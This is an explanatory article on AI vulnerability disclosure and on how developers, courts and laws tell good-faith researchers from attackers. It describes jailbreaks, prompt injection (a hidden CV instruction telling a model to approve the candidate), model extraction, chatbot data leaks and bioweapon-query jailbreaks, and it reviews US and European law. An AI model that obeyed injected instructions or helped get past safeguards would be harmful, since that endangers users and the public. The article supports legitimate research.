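# Telling security researchers from malicious actors when AI vulnerabilities are disclosed

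## What an AI vulnerability is, and why researchers and attackers act alike

An AI vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone make an AI system do what its developer (the company that builds or operates it) has tried to prevent. Security researchers look for these weaknesses so that someone can fix them, while malicious actors look for them to steal data, commit fraud or get dangerous instructions from a chatbot. Both use much the same methods, so a developer that notices someone probing its model often cannot tell from the probing alone what the person intends. Developers, courts, online platforms and governments all have to judge intent from other evidence.

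The vocabulary is not quite settled. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting form, uses "flaw" as the broadest word. It covers any condition or behaviour that allows a breach of a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, whether or not anyone means harm or harm has happened yet. An "incident" is an event that has already caused harm or broken a policy. Safety engineers call a condition that may lead to an incident a "hazard", and security people call it a "vulnerability".

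### Jailbreaks, injections, extraction and ordinary bugs

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce output its safeguards should block. For example, a bookshop might forbid its chatbot to reveal how novels end, and a customer might word a question so that the chatbot reveals an ending anyway. This minor jailbreak is also narrow, meaning it works for only one kind of request. A universal jailbreak works across most forbidden topics.

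NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines prompt injection as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt written by a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter's software asks a language model to score each CV, and one candidate has hidden a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it. The recruiter sets off the attack by running the file through the software, without the candidate ever touching the system. Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap, since the bookshop customer who overrides the designer's rule has arguably done both.

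In model extraction, someone sends a model many queries to learn about its internal structure or its parameters, the numbers set during training that developers usually keep confidential. NIST cites work by Carlini and colleagues, who recovered the hidden dimension of language models in commercial use. The hidden dimension is the length of the list of numbers a model uses internally to represent each piece of text. Knowing it harms nobody directly, but extraction is often a step towards stronger attacks that rely on knowledge of a model's internals.

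Finally, an AI product is also a website with accounts and a database, so it can have the same flaws as any other website. The best known is SQL injection, where the site passes what a visitor types to the database as a command. A tester might notice that a stray quotation mark in a chatbot's sign-up form produces a database error. This flaw doesn't involve the model, and security professionals have had nearly thirty years to learn how to handle it.

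### How disclosure works for ordinary software

The usual practice is coordinated disclosure: the finder reports the flaw privately to those who can fix it, and publishes only after an agreed time. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, divides the process into six phases. For a faulty sign-up form in a software package that many companies run, they would go roughly like this:

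1. Discovery: a researcher, who need not be an academic, finds that the form passes commands to the database.
2. Reporting: she sends a report to the vendor, or to a third-party coordinator if necessary.
3. Validation and prioritization: an analyst checks that the report is accurate and ranks it against the others waiting.
4. Remediation: the vendor writes and tests a fix, ideally a patch, and the researcher confirms that it works.
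5. Public awareness: the vendor, the researcher or both publish an advisory describing the flaw and the remedy.
6. Deployment: the companies that run the software install the fix.

Publication comes before the last phase because the vendor cannot make changes on its customers' machines, and customers have to hear about the problem before they will act.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) with the National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts. The guidance recommends that vendors publish a policy stating which systems outsiders may test and how, and that they answer reports within a set time, such as two to three business days. Vendors should also give the flaw a CVE identifier, the standard catalogue number for a publicly known vulnerability,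 and let the researcher check the fix. The guidance warns that long secrecy does not necessarily reduce risk, since a malicious actor may find the same flaw independently.

A bug bounty adds payment to this process. The company publishes rules, outsiders test within them, and the company pays for valid reports. This gives outsiders a lawful way to earn money from flaws they might otherwise sell or keep secret.

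### What changes when the flaw is in a model

Much of software vulnerability disclosure practice carries over badly to AI. An advisory about a software bug can often warn customers without giving attackers a working exploit, because building one from the description takes skill. A jailbreak may be a paragraph of plain text that anyone can copy and paste, and a description precise enough to be useful may come close to being the exploit. Longpre and colleagues note that many jailbreaks end up on social media, sometimes irresponsibly, and partly blame reporting channels that even experienced AI researchers struggle to find.

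One technique may also work on several developers' models. NIST calls an attack "transferable" if it works on models other than the one where it was found, and notes that attackers can develop such an attack on a model whose files are public and then use it against a closed commercial one. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports that Rony Utevsky, a researcher at the security firm Adversa, found a method that made Elon Musk's chatbot Grok leak users' personal data and also got past safety rules in Google's Gemini.

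With a transferable flaw, it is no longer obvious whom to tell. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, so the finder has to notify each company herself, on forms that range from 7 to 53 fields. If she tells only one company and publishes once it has a fix, she exposes the rest. But the more companies she tells, the more likely the flaw is to leak, a problem CISA and its partners raise about ordinary software.

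SQL injection can be fixed, because programmers can write database queries so that the database never reads a visitor's text as a command. David C argues that language models offer no such boundary. A model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and nothing in that operation separates instructions from data. Prompt injection may therefore never go away as SQL injection largely has. Filtering out known bad phrases does not solve it, because attackers can reword an attack in endless ways. He advises limiting the damage, for instance by denying a model that reads strangers' emails any access to powerful tools.

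Remediation can then reduce the risk without eliminating the flaw, and a researcher who waits for a fix before publishing may wait a long time. Grok was still leaking data in August 2026, according to SC Media, though its operator had known of the flaw since June. It is difficult to tell from outside whether the delay reflects slow handling or a hard problem.

### Not every flaw calls for secrecy

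Reporting a flaw privately makes sense when secrecy keeps attackers from using it while a fix is on the way. Many AI flaws don't meet that condition. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, divides AI flaws into two categories.

Transluce considers a flaw a security vulnerability if people widely agree that the behaviour is undesirable, malicious actors could exploit it to do concrete harm in the near term, and a specific, feasible technical fix exists. Conventional security bugs generally qualify, as does a small minority of weaknesses in safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks and those that bear on offensive hacking or biological weapons. Transluce generally warns the developer about these vulnerabilities before publishing them.

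Most of the rest are behavioral flaws, such as a chatbot flattering its users, mishandling a mental health crisis, manipulating people or producing hate speech. For these flaws, Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer any advance warning. It asks whether a fix exists or the problem is still an open scientific question, whether the developer is likely to act during a period of silence, and whether silence serves the public at all. If a chatbot encourages delusions, for example, disclosure helps people who are choosing a chatbot and gives an attacker very little.

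The requirement of a feasible fix is a little hard to apply to universal jailbreaks. If rewording defeats filters as easily as David C believes, a complete fix for these jailbreaks may not exist either. Presumably a fix for the particular jailbreak is enough. Transluce does allow for systems that nobody can patch, such as models whose files anyone can download, and in those cases it may withhold dangerous details from the public altogether.

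The division matters for judging people as well as flaws. Someone who posts screenshots of a sycophantic chatbot without first telling the company has done nothing suspicious. Posting a working universal jailbreak without warning the company is much harder to defend, though it does not prove malice.

### Why the act does not reveal the intent

Researchers at Cisco, the networking company, tried to get information about biological weapons from major chatbots. They got past the safety filters within five turns, with success rates of up to 88%, and no chatbot they tested resisted fully, as Constantin (2026) reports in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*. Somebody who wanted to build a weapon could have typed the same messages and received the same answers, so the logs of the two conversations would match.

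The standard definitions do not distinguish researchers from attackers. NIST describes a jailbreak as an attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs", but a researcher testing whether the restrictions hold also intends to circumvent them. The definition covers this shared intent but not the further purpose that separates her from an attacker. NIST also lists bug bounties and expert red teaming (structured attempts to find a system's flaws by attacking it) among the ways to evaluate a model's defences.

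Good practice in security testing makes researchers look even more like attackers. CISA and its partners want suppliers to permit methods that mimic those of real attackers, because arbitrary limits do not constrain criminals and so make a test less informative. The main limit they set is that testers should exploit a flaw only as far as needed to confirm that it exists. This distinguishes testers from attackers, but the difference may show only after the break-in has begun. David C suggests monitoring for failed attempts, since an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works, but researchers refine theirs too, so monitoring has the same difficulty telling them apart.

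Even a well-made reporting form mostly leaves out the reporter's own motives. The one that Longpre and colleagues designed includes the question "Could this flaw be used by someone with bad intent?", which sorts flaws by what others might do with them. For a few kinds of material, intent may not matter legally. Possessing child sexual abuse images can be a crime whatever the reason, so a researcher who documents that a model generates them may break the law by keeping the evidence.

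Since the act settles so little, those who have to judge it use five other kinds of evidence:

- Permission: did the developer authorise the testing, through a contract, a published policy or a bug bounty?
- Conduct: did the person stop once the flaw was clear, leave other people's data alone, and tell someone who could fix it?
- Track record: has the person reported real flaws before, and how did they handle them?
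- Identity: who is the person, who employs them, and has anyone checked?
- Content of the request: what did the person ask the model for? Encrypting a named hospital's files has no defensive reading. Checking whether a flaw is exploitable is a dual-use request, one that serves defence and attack equally well.

Laws and company policies group several of these under the term "good-faith research", which roughly means testing that aims to find and fix flaws while avoiding harm, though the exact criteria vary.

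These five kinds of evidence become available at different times. A developer can have someone's identity, track record and permission on file before they make a request, so these suit decisions about whom to let past a safeguard. The content of a request is available when the person makes it. The most telling conduct, what someone does with a finding, comes last, and a court can weigh it but an automated filter cannot. Missing information about a person is also weak evidence of guilt. CISA and its partners suggest that suppliers consider accepting anonymous reports, because some legitimate researchers prefer not to give their names.

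### Two kinds of error

Any test based on such evidence will sometimes be wrong. It may treat an attacker as a researcher (a false acceptance) or a researcher as an attacker (a false rejection). With the same evidence, a stricter test produces fewer false acceptances but more false rejections.

False acceptance mainly harms people who had no say in the decision. If a thief passes as a tester and learns how to make a chatbot leak data, the chatbot's users have their data stolen. If the subject is biological weapons, the possible victims include people who have never used a chatbot. The developer's reputation also suffers, and it may be sued, but it is usually harmed less than the victims are.

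False rejection first harms the researcher, who may have an account suspended or receive a lawyer's letter. It can also drive away other allies. CISA has complained that companies, open-source projects and government agencies sometimes do this by meeting unsolicited reports with "fear, uncertainty, and doubt". A missing policy can have the same effect even when nobody is hostile. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, an order to US federal agencies, warns that an agency turns away people who would help protect the public when it has not said how to report a flaw. In AI, many researchers do not report the flaws they find, or tell only one of the affected developers, according to Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Companies cannot fix flaws they never hear about, and the next person to find one may be an attacker, so this error harms users too.

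A developer is likely to notice wrongly trusting an attacker far more than wrongly rejecting a researcher. The first mistake can cause a public scandal for the company, whereas nobody sees the report that a banned researcher never sent. Companies left to themselves will therefore probably err towards rejection. How bad that is depends on the flaw. Wrongly trusting someone does almost no harm if the flaw is a chatbot's sycophancy, so there is little reason to be strict. But if the flaw is a universal jailbreak that unlocks help with biological weapons, a single false acceptance could outweigh a great many lost reports.

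## What the law counts as good-faith research

Under American computer-crime law, a researcher who had permission to use the computer she tested may have committed no offence, whatever her motive. Her good faith matters mainly when permission is missing or in doubt, and even then it only gives a federal prosecutor a reason not to charge her.

One example can illustrate all the tests. A researcher pays for a subscription to a chatbot whose terms of service forbid attempts to bypass its safeguards. She writes a jailbreak, gets the chatbot to answer questions it should refuse, saves the answers and publishes an article about the technique. She has broken her contract with the developer. Whether she has broken any federal law depends mostly on two statutes, one on computer access and the other on digital locks on copyrighted works.

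### Permission under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main US law against hacking, carries both criminal and civil penalties, according to the law firm Kaufman & Canoles' *Department of Justice Updates Criminal Enforcement Policy for CFAA Violations*. An outsider who breaks into a computer accesses it "without authorization", while someone with a legitimate login "exceeds authorized access" by using it to get information they are not entitled to.

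For a long time it was unclear what "entitled" meant. If a website's terms of service can take away a user's entitlement, then breaking those terms is a federal crime. The researcher in the example would be a criminal, and so would anyone who broke a dating site's terms by lying about their age.

The Supreme Court rejected the broadest version of this reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had a valid login to a database of licence plates. He took money to look up a plate, although his department allowed searches only for police work. The Court held, six to three, that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to get plate records from that database and his corrupt motive made no difference. The majority compared areas of a computer to gates that are either up or down. A person breaks this part of the Act only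 by obtaining information from files, folders, databases or other areas that are off limits to them.

In a footnote, the Court did not decide whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, makes access unauthorized, or whether a written rule can be enough.

The paying subscriber in the example has a strong case after *Van Buren* because the developer let her use the chatbot, even though it dislikes how she used it. But a criminal who jailbreaks the same chatbot from his own paid account, hoping for help with malware, can make the same argument. He may commit other crimes with what he learns, but the access rule depends on permission, regardless of purpose, so it protects researchers without distinguishing them from other users.

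### The 2022 charging policy

On 19 May 2022, the Justice Department revised its instructions to prosecutors, saying that it was directing them for the first time not to charge good-faith security research. The change may be smaller than that suggests. *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the rule as the department's longstanding informal position.

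The instructions themselves are in the prosecutors' manual, in the Department of Justice's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* chapter. To charge access "without authorization", a prosecutor needs evidence that nobody with the power to grant access had given the defendant any, under any circumstances, and that the defendant knew the facts that made this so. The conditions for charging someone with exceeding authorised access are more detailed:

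- The computer has separate areas, such as files, folders, user accounts or databases.
- Code or configuration separates them, rather than a contract, terms of service or an employee policy.
- The defendant may enter some areas, but others are off limits unconditionally.
- The defendant entered a forbidden area.
- The defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised.

The department thus answered the question from the *Van Buren* footnote mostly in favour of technical barriers. A written rule can still support a charge if it bars someone from a particular file or account in all circumstances, but a conditional rule, such as "you may use this service unless you try to jailbreak it", cannot. The department also will not charge anyone solely for breaking the terms of a web service that the public can join by free or paid registration. Most chatbots are such services, so the researcher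 in the example should be safe from a federal access charge regardless of her motives.

If a case does meet these conditions, the prosecutor must still decide whether charging it would serve the department's goals. The manual lists eight factors to consider, including the sensitivity of the system, the likely harm, and whether the access was part of a larger crime. Another is that a novel technique or a new area of criminal activity can increase the need for deterrence, which could count against researchers because they specialise in novel techniques.

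Good faith is the eighth factor. Prosecutors should decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant's conduct consisted of good-faith security research and that the defendant intended it to. The department took its definition from a 2021 recommendation by the Register of Copyrights, the head of the US Copyright Office. It has three elements:

1. Purpose: the person accesses the computer "solely" for good-faith testing, investigation or correction of a security flaw or vulnerability.
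2. Method: the person works in a manner "designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public".
3. Use: the person uses the resulting information "primarily" to make that class of devices or services, or the people who use them, safer or more secure.

The change from "solely" to "primarily" presumably lets a researcher also use her findings to get a conference talk or a job offer. Surprisingly, no element requires her to tell the developer, so publishing without warning is not automatically bad faith, though any danger it creates for others can count against her.

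The department's one example of false research is looking for security holes in order to extort the owner, which "might be called 'research,' but is not in good faith". The manual does not treat payment as suspicious in itself, and bug bounties would make little sense if it did. The difference is whether the owner offered the money or the finder demanded it with a threat.

"Security" is the hardest word to apply to AI. Making a chatbot leak data exposes a security flaw on any reading, but showing that it gives worse mortgage advice to black customers may not, even though the finding is important. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer at the bug bounty company HackerOne, told CyberScoop in January 2026 that the department's policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). HackerOne had pressed the department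 to explain how the policy applies to AI systems but got no further guidance.

The manual still contained the policy in May 2026, with May 2022 given as the date of its last update.

### Digital locks and the request to cover AI research

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing a "technological measure" that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a DVD. Copyright also covers software, so a researcher who breaks a digital lock to inspect the program inside a car or a router can violate the section even if she owns the device and copies nothing.

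Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Register of Copyrights, grants temporary exemptions from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act's ban on bypassing access controls. One covers good-faith security research, and the Justice Department took its definition of such research from that rulemaking. But the exemption applies only if the researcher lawfully acquired the device she tests or has authorisation from the owner or operator of the computer. A researcher testing a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers meets neither condition if the developer objects.

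In the rulemaking that ended in 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for a new exemption for research on bias in generative AI models. HackerOne, the industry group Hacking Policy Council and others backed the request, which became "Class 4", and asked to extend it to other harmful outputs, such as discrimination, sexual imagery and copyright infringement. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of AI safety research. Trade groups for app makers, entertainment companies and disc-encryption licensors opposed the exemption. They argued that it was far too broad and that the real obstacle was the companies' terms of service, which the Copyright Office has no power to override.

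The Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusing the exemption in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). She agreed that the research is valuable and probably doesn't infringe copyright. But after examining three kinds of barrier, she concluded that section 1201 was not preventing the research, because the techniques the researchers described probably did not violate the section.

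A password check is a classic access control, and a researcher who hacked one might well violate section 1201. But the researchers described opening new accounts or using their accounts in ways the terms forbid. Most district courts that have considered the matter hold that using valid credentials is not circumvention, even when the user has no permission to use them, because the login system still worked as designed.

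Rate limits, which cap how many requests a user may send in a given time, fail a different part of the definition. A measure controls access if the user has to apply information or a process, with the copyright owner's authority, to get in, but a rate limit only requires the user to slow down. Researchers who program their software to wait longer after each refusal are complying with the limit, and the Register noted that OpenAI's documentation explains how to do this.

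The Register devoted the most analysis to jailbreaks. Developers build safeguards by filtering what goes in and out of a model, adding hidden instructions to the user's prompt, and training the model to refuse. In the Register's view, none of these works like a lock, because users need no key, and an almost endless variety of prompts gets through in ordinary use. A jailbreak is another prompt, and the record did not show that the system processes it differently from any other. She thought the closest thing to conventional circumvention was adding a string of seemingly random text to a prompt, but she doubted that even this disables the safeguard any more than clever wording does.

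The evidence suggested that account bans had harmed research. One team had left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiments because repeated jailbreak attempts led to suspension. Midjourney, the image-generation company, twice banned Reid Southen, who was studying whether its model reproduced copyrighted images, and he opened two more accounts to finish the work. Nobody produced an example of a project that section 1201 had stopped. An exemption would not have restored Southen's accounts. The Register added that an exemption might even have done harm by implying that similar work outside its scope was illegal when it probably was not.

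The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that advises on these exemptions, agreed with the Register about new accounts and rate limits but not about all jailbreaks. Many chatbots have a "system prompt", hidden instructions from the developer that they are trained not to reveal. The agency argued that a researcher who uses a jailbreak to extract the system prompt circumvents a measure that protects a text. This distinction seems reasonable, because extracting an existing document that someone has tried to keep secret resembles opening a locked file in a way that getting a chatbot to write something new does not. The Register nevertheless stood by her view of jailbreaks as the record described them.

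She also rejected the agency's fallback suggestion to read "security flaw or vulnerability" in the existing exemption as covering at least some biased or discriminatory outputs. She wrote that nobody had formally asked to expand that exemption, and that its limit to lawfully acquired or authorised systems would exclude most of these researchers anyway. The refusal matters beyond copyright because the Justice Department uses the same phrase. Prosecutors may read it more broadly, but no ruling requires them to.

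The Librarian adopted the recommendation in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* called the reasoning good news because it officially stated that common AI research techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201. That probably helps the researcher in the example more than a narrow exemption would have. The reasoning is still an official's opinion, based on a record she repeatedly called thin, and a court could side with the other agency.

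For the next round of exemptions, the U.S. Copyright Office announced on 28 October 2026 that the Register intends to renew every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which will go through a full review. The renewals, which would run from October 2027 to October 2030, include the security-research exemption, according to Gayed's *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (2026). The Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sets deadlines for comments on ten proposed classes: 7 December 2026 for supporters, 22 February 2027 for opponents and 22 March for replies. Gayed names six of the ten, on subjects such as captioning, video games and repair, and none of the six concerns AI research.

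### The same researcher with one fact changed

In the original example, the researcher has a paid account, reads only what the chatbot writes for her, and asks nobody for money. The Justice Department's policy rules out a charge of unauthorized access, and under the Register's reasoning, she seems to have circumvented nothing. Small changes to the facts can alter one of these results but not the other.

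Suppose first that the jailbreak makes the chatbot reveal other users' conversations. Developers normally separate accounts in code, and the department's examples of conduct it may charge include entering someone else's account on a shared service. This researcher never logged in as anyone else, because the chatbot fetched the data for her. The manual doesn't address that situation, but a prosecutor could plausibly argue that it doesn't matter who fetched the data. Her knowledge would then matter a great deal. The first leaked conversation may have surprised her, but by the fiftieth she would have known what the jailbreak did. Good faith matters here too, since a researcher who stops once she has confirmed the leak looks very different from one who collects everything she can.

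Under section 1201, the leak may make no difference if she only typed prompts. Breaking the login system to reach the same conversations would much more clearly be circumvention.

Suppose she doesn't read anyone's data but tells the developer that she will publish the jailbreak unless it pays her. She loses any claim to good faith, but she does not commit an access offence, because a later demand for money cannot make permitted access unauthorized. The demand itself falls under other provisions. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has a separate offence for certain threats involving computers and stolen data, and a more general federal statute forbids extortion by threats to someone's property or reputation. If the developer pays and calls the payment a bounty, as Uber did in 2016 with people who had taken its users' data, that label does not determine whether the demand was lawful.

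Finally, suppose she signs up under a false name. The department names fictional accounts and pseudonyms as breaches of contract that it will not treat as crimes under the Act. But if the developer sends her an unambiguous written order to stop, such as a cease-and-desist letter, the department considers her unauthorised once she has received and understood it. An automated suspension notice may or may not be clear enough. Opening a new account after a ban is still not circumvention under section 1201, as the Register and the telecommunications agency agreed. Southen's extra accounts were therefore outside the copyright rule, but they would have been riskier under the hacking statute if Midjourney had sent him a cease-and-desist letter.

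| Facts | Access charge under the 2022 policy | Good-faith definition | Section 1201, on the Register's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid account, jailbreak, article | No | Probably met if the flaw concerns security | Probably no violation |
| Chatbot reveals other users' data | Possible, especially if she continues knowingly | Depends on how much she reads and what she does with it | Probably no violation by prompts alone; likely if she hacks the login |
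| She demands money for silence | Still no, though extortion laws may apply | Failed | No change |
| Account under a false name | No | No automatic effect | No violation |
| New account after a clear written order to stop | Possible | Harder to show | No violation |

### Private lawsuits, state prosecutors and hindsight

The Justice Department's 2022 policy instructs the department's own lawyers. It states that it creates no rights anyone can enforce in court, so a defendant cannot have a case dismissed because a prosecutor ignored it. The department can also change the policy without approval from Congress.

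The Justice Department's charging policy has no effect on civil claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out. A company can sue if it meets conditions that usually include at least $5,000 in losses within a year, and the cost of investigating an intrusion can count towards that sum. It must also prove unauthorised access. The question in the *Van Buren* footnote remains open in private suits, so the company's lawyers may argue that the terms of service made the access unauthorised, an argument federal prosecutors have agreed not to make. The company can also sue for breach of contract. That is the developer's strongest claim in the original example, and neither federal good-faith rule protects the researcher against it.

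The policy does not bind state prosecutors either. Every state has its own computer-crime law, and a state can charge someone under that law if it covers the conduct, even when federal prosecutors decline to.

These gaps explain why Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, thought that even a successful Class 4 petition would not have been enough. Researchers could still have been liable under the hacking statute, and the developer could still have closed their accounts. Klyman and colleagues ask Congress to protect research on generative AI platforms by law. Several companies had indicated that they would not change their practices until the government made them, which suggests that voluntary promises not to sue will remain uneven.

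A researcher has to decide what to do before anyone rules on her good faith, and whoever rules on it will infer it from what she did. The Justice Department tells its lawyers that they can prove knowledge from a defendant's own statements and behaviour, from messages she received, and from the presence of technology meant to keep people out, even if it failed. Her notes, the number of records she opened and the care she took in publishing all become evidence of what she intended.

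Research papers in the Class 4 record include warnings, print only a few examples, and shorten or remove harmful outputs. These precautions are good evidence that the research was designed to avoid harm. A researcher who plans them in advance can point to the plan instead of relying only on her word that she meant well.

### What the state AI bills leave out

Disclose.io, a group that promotes legal protection for security researchers, reviewed ten AI bills from seven states in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). When the review was published in August, four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. They mainly require large developers to publish safety plans, assess catastrophic risks and report incidents. None creates an offence for researchers, and none contains a legal safe harbor for authorised security research that uses an advanced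 model.

Disclose.io's concern differs slightly from the one in the running example because it involves a researcher who uses a chatbot as a tool, perhaps to help examine a hospital's network with the hospital's permission. The chatbot's developer sees a dual-use request but cannot see the contract with the hospital. If a statute also requires the developer to reduce the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks, the developer has another reason to refuse.

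A Michigan bill and a stalled Illinois bill count a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" among the critical risks a developer must plan for, without mentioning whether the system's owner agreed to it. California's law and several others instead cover attacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. This wording excludes a tester who directs each step, but may not exclude one who starts an automated agent on an authorised test and leaves it running.

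Connecticut's law comes closest to solving the problem. It defines a cyberattack as access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" that damages data or a system. An authorised test therefore falls outside the risk that developers must address. Disclose.io recommends this definition to other states but distinguishes it from a safe harbor, which would forbid developers to treat such a test as misuse.

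The effect of these bills is easy to overstate. No ordinary security test comes near their catastrophic thresholds, which are typically more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Developers were also refusing hacking requests before any of the bills existed. Disclose.io presents the extra caution as an inference from developers' incentives. That inference seems plausible, but no one can tell from the bills' text alone how many legitimate requests developers refuse because of them.

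### Defences in other countries

Some European countries have written protection for researchers into criminal law, which binds prosecutors in a way the American policy does not. Portugal did so in December 2025, when Decree-Law 125/2025 added an article to its cybercrime law that exempts certain acts from punishment because they serve the public interest in cybersecurity. The researcher must aim only to find vulnerabilities she did not create and to improve security by disclosing them. She may not seek any financial gain beyond her normal professional pay. She must report the flaw immediately to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre and, within ten days of the fix, delete any data she obtained. The law also rules out certain methods, including phishing, password theft and attacks that overload a service.

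Belgium has a similar defence in its cybersecurity law of April 2024. A researcher must act without intent to defraud or harm, and do no more than is necessary and proportionate to verify and report the flaw. She must send a first notice to the organisation concerned and to the national cybersecurity centre within 24 hours of the discovery, and a full report within 72 hours. She also needs the centre's agreement to publish.

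Both laws still refer to intent, but they also require acts that others can check, such as reporting on time. That gives honest researchers more certainty than the American definition, provided they know the rules before they start. The researcher in the example would probably not qualify under either law because she published without first telling anyone, a step the American definition doesn't explicitly require.

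Germany and the United Kingdom had no comparable defence at the end of 2025. Germany's justice ministry published a draft law in November 2024 that would have exempted researchers who access a system to find a flaw and intend to report it, but the governing coalition collapsed within days and the draft was never passed. The next coalition promised in 2025 to give security researchers legal certainty. In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access an offence whatever the person's motive. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, said in December 2025 that the government was considering a statutory defence for researchers.

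None of these rules was written with jailbreaks in mind, and someone who jailbreaks a chatbot from her own account may not need a defence at all. Germany's main hacking offence requires a person to overcome a security measure and reach data not meant for them. That fits a leak of other users' conversations much better than a newly written answer to a forbidden question. The British Act leaves more room for doubt, because liability depends partly on whether the person had consent to access "of the kind in question", and a developer could argue that its terms withhold consent to jailbreaking.

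If a researcher does need a legal defence, the Portuguese and Belgian ones depend on her having found a vulnerability. The EU directive that both laws implement describes a vulnerability as a weakness in a digital product or service that a cyber threat can exploit. A jailbreak that exposes personal data should qualify, and a universal jailbreak that helps criminals write malware arguably does too. A biased answer probably doesn't. Belgium's rule on publication also raises a problem specific to AI. If a flaw has no complete fix, as David C expects of prompt injection, there may be no obvious point at which the cybersecurity centre would agree to let the researcher publish.

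## Company promises not to sue or ban researchers

A researcher whose jailbreak breaks no federal law has probably still broken her contract with the developer, which can sue her for breach or close her account. The developer can also promise in advance to do neither. Software companies have made such promises for years, usually in their policies on how outsiders should report flaws. AI developers have been slower to extend them to jailbreaks.

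### How a policy turns a breach into permitted testing

Each developer publishes a usage policy listing forbidden uses of its models, and its terms of service make breaking that policy a breach of contract. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney all prohibited jailbreaks or similar ways of bypassing a model's safeguards. Such clauses apply regardless of the user's motive.

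A disclosure policy can undo this. The policy of GitHub, the code-hosting company, is a clear example for ordinary software. GitHub treats research that follows its bug bounty rules as "authorized" conduct under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. It promises not to sue researchers or report them to the police for accidental or good-faith violations, and it grants a limited exemption from site rules that the research would otherwise break.

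GitHub's promise not to sue binds only GitHub, but its description of the research as "authorized" may also protect a researcher from prosecution, since federal hacking law depends on whether she had permission. A company's consent cannot excuse her from other laws, such as those against possessing child sexual abuse images.

Without the exemption from site rules, a researcher could break those rules by doing testing that the company had invited. OpenAI's bug bounty rules, as of July 2024, avoided this conflict by giving the bounty policy precedence over other agreements. To comply, a tester had to use only her own accounts, report flaws promptly and make no threats. If she found other people's data, she had to stop and delete her copies. She also had to keep the details confidential until OpenAI released them, which it aimed to do within 90 days. OpenAI wrote that the rules "help us distinguish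 between good-faith hacking and malicious attacks".

Several of these rules govern what the researcher does after the jailbreak works. Her permission is therefore provisional when she sends the prompt, because whether she has broken the rules depends partly on whether she later reports what she finds.

### Lawsuits and bans are separate threats

A legal safe harbor is a promise not to take legal action over research that meets stated conditions. A technical safe harbor is a promise not to suspend or block the accounts of people doing such research. A developer that offers only a legal safe harbor can still ban everyone who tests its models without breaking its promise.

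For most AI researchers, a ban is probably a more immediate danger than a lawsuit, which is slow, expensive and public. A company can close an account in seconds without proving anything. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity.

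Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen more than once, and his case came up in the copyright rulemaking. The company gave him no warning, explanation or refund. The cost soon reached hundreds of dollars, and opening a new account was difficult because Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

Midjourney also changed its terms to threaten users who knowingly infringe someone's copyright and cost the company money: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". It is unclear whether this could apply to someone who produces infringing images only to expose the problem, so a researcher considering such a project would have good reason to worry.

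Fear of bans also affects which models researchers study. Many prefer Meta's Llama models, which they can download and run on their own computers, so they have no account to lose. Some may also choose milder subjects, such as a model's text rather than its images.

The evidence for these effects is thin. It comes from informal discussions among the paper's authors, who include Southen, and their colleagues, all of whom had chosen to do safety research. It shows that companies have banned researchers, but not how often, or how many people never started such research.

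### What seven developers offered in early 2024

Longpre and colleagues compared the published policies of seven developers, looking for a legal safe harbor and several measures that would make bans less arbitrary.

| Developer | Legal safe harbor | Explains how it enforces its rules | Gives users reasons | Has an appeals process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and some model safety research | Yes | No | Yes |
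| Anthropic | Security research only | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Security research only | No | No | No |
| Google | None found | No | Partly | No |
| Inflection | None found | No | Partly | Yes |
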